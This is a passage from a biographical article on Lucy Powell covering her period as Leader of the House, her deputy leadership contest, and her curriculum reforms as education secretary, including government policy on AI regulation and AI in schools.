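The Modernisation Committee's largest piece of work under Powell was its inquiry into access, which began on 20 March 2025. The inquiry came out of a consultation in which hundreds of people who worked in Parliament gave their views. By July the committee had held seven hearings, with witnesses including disabled MPs and senior officials. It had also named two other themes, better use of the Commons' time and more certainty about its timetable, but had not opened an inquiry into either by October, when Campbell answered a question about its progress (UK Parliament (2025)).

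Powell began this reform, but the report came out in December, three months after she had left office. Only 12% of the Palace of Westminster was step-free, according to Wired-Gov's *Accessibility must become priority for House of Commons* (2025). The committee recommended an outside advisory group and regular progress reports on the problems earlier audits had found. Officials were still setting up the group when MPs debated the findings the following April, as Hansard's *Modernisation Committee Report* (2026) shows.

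She had less success in getting ministers to make announcements to Parliament before they spoke to the media. She told the Procedure Committee that she had pressed the cabinet on this, and that ministers had made 54 statements in 49 sitting days. But in May and June 2025 she twice had to answer urgent questions about it, the second from her Conservative shadow, Jesse Norman (Hansard's *Government Announcements* (2025)). Norman (2025) had complained in March that her Thursday sessions were in "a little bit of a rut".

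### The AI bill that did not appear

Labour pledged in its manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech two weeks after the election, the government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developers, and none of the 39 bills was an AI bill. Powell, who a year earlier had wanted to license developers, now helped decide the order in which bills came forward. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, was responsible for AI policy.

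At the end of July 2024, a minister told the House of Lords that the government would consult on the new law (Hansard (2024)). Almost a year later, Chris Bryant, a technology minister, said only that ministers would introduce proposals as soon as they had some (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). In July 2025, his colleague Feryal Clark promised a consultation "later this year" (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). When Powell left office in September, the government had published neither the consultation nor a bill.

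MPs sometimes raised AI with Powell on Thursdays, often over copyright. In March 2025 the Labour MP Perran Moon asked her to reassure artists and writers in Cornwall. According to Hansard's *Business of the House* (2025), she said it was a long-standing principle that creators were paid for their work and controlled its use. In May the Conservative Sir John Whittingdale accused ministers of using "spurious procedural arguments" against a Lords amendment on AI and copyright. Ministers had claimed that the amendment involved public spending, on which the Lords have little say.

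Powell did not defend that claim. She said the government was trying to balance the creative industries against the AI industry, and that "we will legislate in future on some of those issues" (Hansard). She added that a consultation was running, although the one on copyright had closed in February. Her remark about legislating was her clearest promise of an AI law as Leader, but it was about who pays for training data, while the manifesto pledge was about the safety of the models.

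A minister explained the delay to the Lords in July 2025, saying that "if we rush the consultation, we will get this wrong" and that the government now had a broader bill in mind (Hansard). The extra time needed to write a broader bill does not explain why the narrow one in the manifesto had to wait for it. UK Parliament's *Government’s Legislative Programme 2026* (2026) still listed no artificial intelligence bill.

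### The run on the pound and the "dog whistle"

In July 2024 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said she had found a £22 billion gap in that year's budget. Among other savings, she took winter fuel payments away from all but the poorest pensioners. Powell defended the decision in early September, saying that without the cuts there might have been a run on the pound (a rush by investors to sell the currency). Several economists told the Financial Times that this was wrong, and Ben Zaranko of the Institute for Fiscal Studies called the suggestion "silly".

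Powell's fear had some basis, since the pound had fallen sharply after Liz Truss's unfunded tax cuts in 2022. But the winter fuel cut was expected to save about £1.4 billion, when the government was spending more than £1.2 trillion a year. The whole July package came to only about £5.5 billion in its first year. In June 2025 the government restored the payment to most pensioners, and there was no run on the pound. Reeves had raised taxes by then, so this is an imperfect test of Powell's claim, but it suggests the economists were right.

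The second dispute did her more harm. In May 2025 she appeared on the BBC radio programme Any Questions? with Tim Montgomerie, a commentator who supports Reform UK. He asked whether she had seen a television documentary about grooming gangs, groups of men who had sexually abused children in several English towns. Powell replied that he was getting out the "dog whistle", meaning language that signals prejudice to listeners who share it. Many of the men convicted in the best-known cases were of Pakistani heritage, and the right had accused Labour of avoiding the subject for that reason.

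Survivors of the abuse condemned her remark. Reform UK called it "abhorrent" and asked Starmer to consider sacking her, and the Conservatives said she should resign. Powell said that she took child exploitation very seriously, that she had been challenging political point-scoring, not the issue itself, and that she was sorry if this had been unclear. Starmer's office gave her its full support.

Her explanation is believable, because politicians had been arguing about the gangs for months. But she dismissed the subject when Montgomerie had barely asked his question and had not yet made any point about it. In June Starmer agreed to a national inquiry, which he had previously resisted.

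### Dismissal

On Thursday 4 September 2025 Powell made her usual announcement of the following week's business (Hansard). The next day Angela Rayner resigned as deputy prime minister because she had underpaid tax on a flat, and Starmer reshuffled his cabinet. He dismissed Powell and replaced her with Alan Campbell, until then the government's chief whip.

Explanations for her dismissal came mostly from unnamed people in the party. Powell had reportedly disagreed with Morgan McSweeney, Starmer's chief of staff, while she was in government. One Labour source said she was "heads and shoulders above" some of the ministers who had kept their jobs. A falling-out with McSweeney would explain why she was dismissed ahead of them, but her friends had an obvious interest in saying so. Several other ministers from the north-west of England also lost their posts, and some in the party complained that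 the region now had too little say in government.

Powell was unhappy about her removal. Rayner had also given up the deputy leadership of the Labour Party, and four days later Powell announced that she would stand for it.

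## Deputy leader and education secretary, 2025 to 2026

Labour's deputy leader holds a party post with no automatic place in government. Candidates must be MPs, and in September 2025 each needed nominations from 80 of Labour's 399 MPs, a fifth of the total. They then needed the support of either 5% of constituency parties (the local branches for each parliamentary seat) or three affiliated organisations, at least two of them trade unions, with 5% of the affiliated membership between them. Party members then voted, along with affiliated supporters, most of whom sign up through a union.

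### The contest with Bridget Phillipson

Six MPs entered the race. Nominations by MPs opened on 9 September and closed two days later. Three candidates withdrew in that time: Alison McGovern, who endorsed Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary; Paula Barker, who endorsed Powell; and Emily Thornberry. Bell Ribeiro-Addy, from the party's left wing, stayed in but received only 24 nominations.

Phillipson received 175 or 177 nominations from MPs and Powell 117 or 119, depending on the published count. Starmer endorsed nobody, but the party widely understood Phillipson to be his choice, and many ministers backed her. Powell's supporters included the cabinet ministers Ed Miliband and Lisa Nandy, and the Tribune Group of soft-left MPs.

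By one count, 221 constituency parties nominated Powell and 140 nominated Phillipson. The train drivers' union ASLEF, the Communication Workers Union and the Fire Brigades Union also endorsed Powell. Both candidates went through to the ballot, which ran from 8 to 23 October.

Powell won by 87,407 votes to 73,536, or 54.3% to 45.7%. Turnout was 16.6%, compared with 58.8% in 2020, when members were also choosing a new leader. She clearly beat the candidate Starmer's allies wanted, but the result is weak evidence of what most of the membership thought, because only about one in eleven eligible voters chose her.

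### Her case for a full-time deputy

Powell promised to be a full-time deputy leader without a ministerial post, unlike Rayner, who had combined the two roles. She argued that a deputy outside the cabinet would not have to defend the government's line in public and could "speak truth" to the leadership. She compared the role to that of a "shop steward", who represents union members in a workplace.

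Phillipson said that Powell would have no clout outside the cabinet and would bring back disunity. The first point was reasonable, because a cabinet minister can argue against a policy in private before the government adopts it, while an outsider often hears about it too late to do more than complain. But Powell would still have some power, because the deputy leader sits on Labour's National Executive Committee (NEC), which decides who may stand as a candidate.

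Tom Blenkinsop, a former Labour MP, called the contest "a proxy war between Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham". Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, could not stand because he was not an MP. He had criticised Powell's dismissal from the cabinet and said he would support either her or Louise Haigh, another former cabinet minister. Powell, who had nominated Burnham for leader in 2015, denied that she was standing on anyone else's behalf.

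Blenkinsop's description was too simple. Powell had been an MP for nearly thirteen years and had supporters with no particular tie to Burnham. Some members surely voted for her because they were unhappy with Starmer, without necessarily wanting Burnham to replace him. Still, her later actions helped Burnham a good deal.

### Tax, benefits and student loans

Before the November 2025 budget, Powell urged Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, to keep Labour's manifesto promise not to raise income tax, National Insurance or VAT. She also called for the complete removal of the two-child limit, which stopped most families from claiming means-tested benefits for a third or later child. She said the government could not cut child poverty substantially without this.

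Reeves abolished the limit from April 2026. She left the main rates of the three taxes alone but froze income tax thresholds for three more years, which takes more from people as their wages rise. Powell got most of what she asked for. Her influence on the decision to end the limit is unclear, since many Labour MPs had been demanding it since the election.

In February 2026 she made fuller use of her independence by contradicting the chancellor in a way that a cabinet minister could not easily have done. After Reeves defended the student loan system as "fair", Powell called it "unfair" and the interest on many graduates' loans "egregious", though she accepted that substantial reform would be expensive.

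### The NEC vote and the change of leader

In January 2026 Burnham tried to stand in a by-election in Gorton and Denton, on the eastern side of Manchester. Labour's leader has to be an MP, so a seat would have allowed him to challenge Starmer. As a serving mayor, he needed the NEC's permission to stand. Eight of the members who decided voted against him, and the chair, Shabana Mahmood, abstained. Powell was reportedly the only one to vote for him.

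The official argument against letting Burnham stand was that Labour would have to fight an expensive election for a new mayor. His supporters suspected that Starmer wanted to keep a rival out of Parliament. Powell dropped the argument once she had lost. She called for unity and described Reform UK as the "poison and cancer" that Labour had to defeat in the by-election. Liz Kendall, a cabinet minister, declined to repeat those words. Labour lost the seat to the Greens, which made the decision to block Burnham look worse.

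Powell publicly supported Starmer in February, when his position was already weak, and suggested that he had agreed to be more "inclusive and collaborative". As the leadership crisis grew, she repeatedly defended Burnham as a possible future leader but would not publicly call for Starmer to go.

Powell never joined an open revolt, but by the summer she was talking about a Burnham government as a real prospect while Starmer was still prime minister. In June she said Miliband would make "a good Chancellor" under Burnham, while complaining about "tittle-tattle" over cabinet jobs. In July she attacked a "boys' club" culture of anonymous briefing in Downing Street, including sexist briefing against women in the party, and said the next leader should change it.

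### Back in the cabinet

Burnham became prime minister in July and appointed Powell education secretary on the 20th. She replaced Phillipson, whom she had beaten in the deputy leadership election nine months earlier. Powell had been Labour's shadow education secretary in 2015 and 2016. She remained deputy leader after the appointment.

This is difficult to reconcile with her promise to members. She had argued that the deputy leadership needed someone's full attention and that its holder should be free to criticise the government. As education secretary, she must run a large department and defend the whole cabinet's decisions. Her argument was about what a deputy leader is for, so it applies just as well under Burnham, though she might say that the party needed an independent voice more under Starmer than under a leader she supports. She showed little reluctance about the change, telling school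 leaders in October that when Burnham made the offer, she "nearly took his hand off".

Two days after the appointment, the Financial Times reported an accusation that Powell had made a misleading claim about her entry to Oxford, where she studied chemistry for a year before moving to King's College London. Several pupils in her year at sixth-form college had received Oxford offers, contrary to her account. It was a small matter, though more awkward for an education secretary than for most ministers.

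She made student loans a priority in her new post. Most of her work in the first months, however, was on what schools teach.

### The curriculum plan

Michael Gove, the Conservative education secretary from 2010 to 2014, rewrote England's national curriculum around factual knowledge, traditional academic subjects and exams. Powell accepts that this raised standards in literacy and numeracy, but has called the curriculum a "straitjacket" for pupils with other talents.

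Powell inherited much of her plan. In 2024 Labour had commissioned a curriculum review from Becky Francis, an education professor, who reported the following year. Burnham also wanted technical routes for pupils from the age of 14. In early September Powell said these might need new qualifications (Kenney, 2026, *Powell considers new GCSE-level technical qualifications*). Three weeks later the government settled on "vocational GCSEs" to replace technical awards (Kenney, 2026, *New 'vocational GCSEs' to replace technical awards*). GCSEs are the exams pupils in England take at about 16, and technical awards are the existing vocational courses for the same age group.

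Powell presented the full plan to the Commons on 30 November. The Department for Education's *New curriculum makes school unmissable and builds vital skills* (2026) lists possible areas for the new GCSEs, including engineering and robotics, data and AI, healthcare, and agriculture. The government would set their content and grading nationally. Powell told MPs that young people could start "building GTA 7, rather than just playing GTA 6 in their bedrooms", a reference to the Grand Theft Auto video games.

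English, maths and science would remain compulsory to 16. Pupils would also take subjects from at least two of four groups: humanities and social sciences, creative subjects, languages, and technical and vocational subjects. A pupil could therefore drop history, geography and languages, as Gopal (2026) points out in *The Lead Untangles*, an explainer for the news site The Lead. Schools would have to offer separate GCSEs in biology, chemistry and physics to every pupil who wanted them.

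The league tables influence which subjects schools encourage pupils to take. The main measure, Progress 8, compares each pupil's results in eight subjects with those of pupils who had similar scores at the end of primary school. English and maths count double. Three of the other six places have been reserved for academic subjects such as sciences, languages, history and geography, so a school that steers pupils towards pottery or engineering instead can damage its score. Powell proposes to change the measure so that creative and vocational subjects can count for more.

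She also wants pupils to spend about three fewer hours in GCSE exams on average, a cut of roughly 10%. She cannot order this herself, because Ofqual, the exams regulator, decides how to regulate GCSEs. The Department for Education's *Letter to Ofqual* (2026) sets out her priorities for the regulator, which include shorter exam time and better assessment of practical skills.

In primary schools, ministers plan to make the grammar, punctuation and spelling test for 10- and 11-year-olds optional, according to Schools Week's *Curriculum and assessment reforms* (2026). Teachers would assess pupils' speaking and listening in the same year, and citizenship would become compulsory from primary school.

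The government is consulting on the draft curriculum and plans to publish the final version in summer 2027. Schools would start teaching it in September 2028, and the new GCSEs would be phased in from September 2029. The next general election is due by August 2029, so a different government could cancel the new exams before any pupil starts a course.

### Objections and replies

Laura Trott, the Conservative shadow education secretary, accused Powell of "taking a wrecking ball to school standards". Two days later the Conservatives called the reforms "evil" and Burnham defended them, as Tes' *Burnham defends curriculum reforms branded ‘evil’ by Tories* (2026) reported.

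Defenders of the current system cite England's results in Pisa, an international test of 15-year-olds. England now ranks in the top ten for maths, reading and science, up from 27th in maths and 25th in reading in 2009. Powell herself has called the rankings "a national success story". But Gopal notes that England's total score has stayed about the same, and that the country rose in the rankings largely because others did worse. Johnny Uttley, a former head teacher, called the record respectable but "hardly the stuff of a standards miracle".

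This weakens the claim that Gove's reforms transformed English schools, though holding steady while other countries declined is still an achievement. This also doesn't show that Powell's plan would do better. Her case rests more on the pupils who do badly under the present system. One in five children are persistently absent, and around a million young people are not in education, work or training. It is uncertain whether vocational GCSEs would bring many of them back, because children miss school for many reasons besides dull lessons.

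The more serious objection is that the new courses could divide pupils by class. Gove warned that schools might come to regard history, geography and languages as too demanding for working-class children. Munira Wilson, the Liberal Democrat education spokesperson, feared a "two-tier system" in which poorer pupils go into vocational courses early while richer ones keep a broad education. Trott similarly said Powell was "creating grammar schools by postcode lottery".

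Burnham answers that academic and technical education should have equal status. The plan moves towards this by bringing vocational courses into the GCSE system and giving them national standards. Many pupils already take technical awards at 14, so Powell would improve an existing route as well as expand it. She also says schools do not have to choose between knowledge and skills.

But schools could still steer pupils according to their background, even with equal status on paper. Powell's plan would reduce the damage to their league table scores from doing so, because pupils could leave out the humanities and languages. She would have a stronger reply to Wilson if the government published who takes each course and acted where poorer pupils were losing access to academic subjects.

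Much would also depend on which of the new subjects each school can afford to teach. Tes' *Vocational GCSEs subject plan revealed in curriculum shake-up* (2026) reported that headteachers' leaders said the subjects would need specialist staff and facilities. They had already asked for more money and training in September, according to Tes' *Leaders demand clarity as Powell proposes new tech qualifications* (2026). Powell has promised schools over £2 billion more this year, but that money has to cover far more than the new subjects.

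Powell called her curriculum proposals the "biggest transformation in a generation", but in Tes' *Why we aimed for recalibration on curriculum, not revolution* (2026), a member of Francis's review panel told teachers that the reforms were measured once they looked past the headlines. Both descriptions are partly true. Francis found that much of the existing system worked well, and Powell has kept its core subjects and most of its exams. But she has gone further than the review in places, and the changes to subject choice could alter what many teenagers study.

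### AI in schools

Powell discussed AI on 15 October in her speech to the Confederation of School Trusts, which represents the organisations that run academies. In *Education Secretary speech at CST Conference 2026*, she said AI could help with children's learning and staff workloads, but that schools had to preserve the "precious human connection at the heart of learning". She acknowledged that AI was already causing "headaches" over homework and project work, and that parents were sending schools complaints written by AI. She said she intended to work with schools to answer the "big questions" it raised, but did not say how.

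Under Powell's curriculum, pupils would learn to recognise misleading content in primary school and study bias in secondary school. They would also learn how algorithms and AI-generated material affect what they see online, according to the Department for Education's *Major National Curriculum overhaul to “equip young people for their fast-changing future”* (2026). A broader computing GCSE would combine programming with practical work on data and AI. As education secretary, Powell has more say over how children learn to use large AI models, whose developers she wanted to license in 2023.

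The plan to test practical skills could face the homework problem she described, since supervised exams are one of the easiest places to keep AI out. A teacher can watch a pupil build a robot but cannot easily tell whether the pupil wrote the accompanying report. Ofqual will need to address this if practical assessment is to count for more.

Georgia Gould, Powell's junior minister for schools, said in September that human skills matter "deeply" in a world of AI, while defending plans to get more pupils to take arts subjects (Whittaker, 2026, *Human skills matter ‘deeply’ in a world of AI, says minister*). In early November Paul Waugh, another of her junior ministers, said the government was working on a code of practice for educational technology (Tes, 2026, *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister*). He worried that some products used features borrowed from games to keep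 children on screens.

Two weeks later Waugh said schools should not use AI chatbots, according to Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). This sounds stricter than Powell's speech, although schools could still use other AI tools to plan lessons or reduce paperwork. Helen Hayes, the Labour MP who chairs the Education Committee, had already said in September that schools "urgently need" a framework for AI, in an interview for Tes' *Helen Hayes* (2026).

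### The government's position on an AI law

On 30 November, the day Powell presented her curriculum, Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, 2026).
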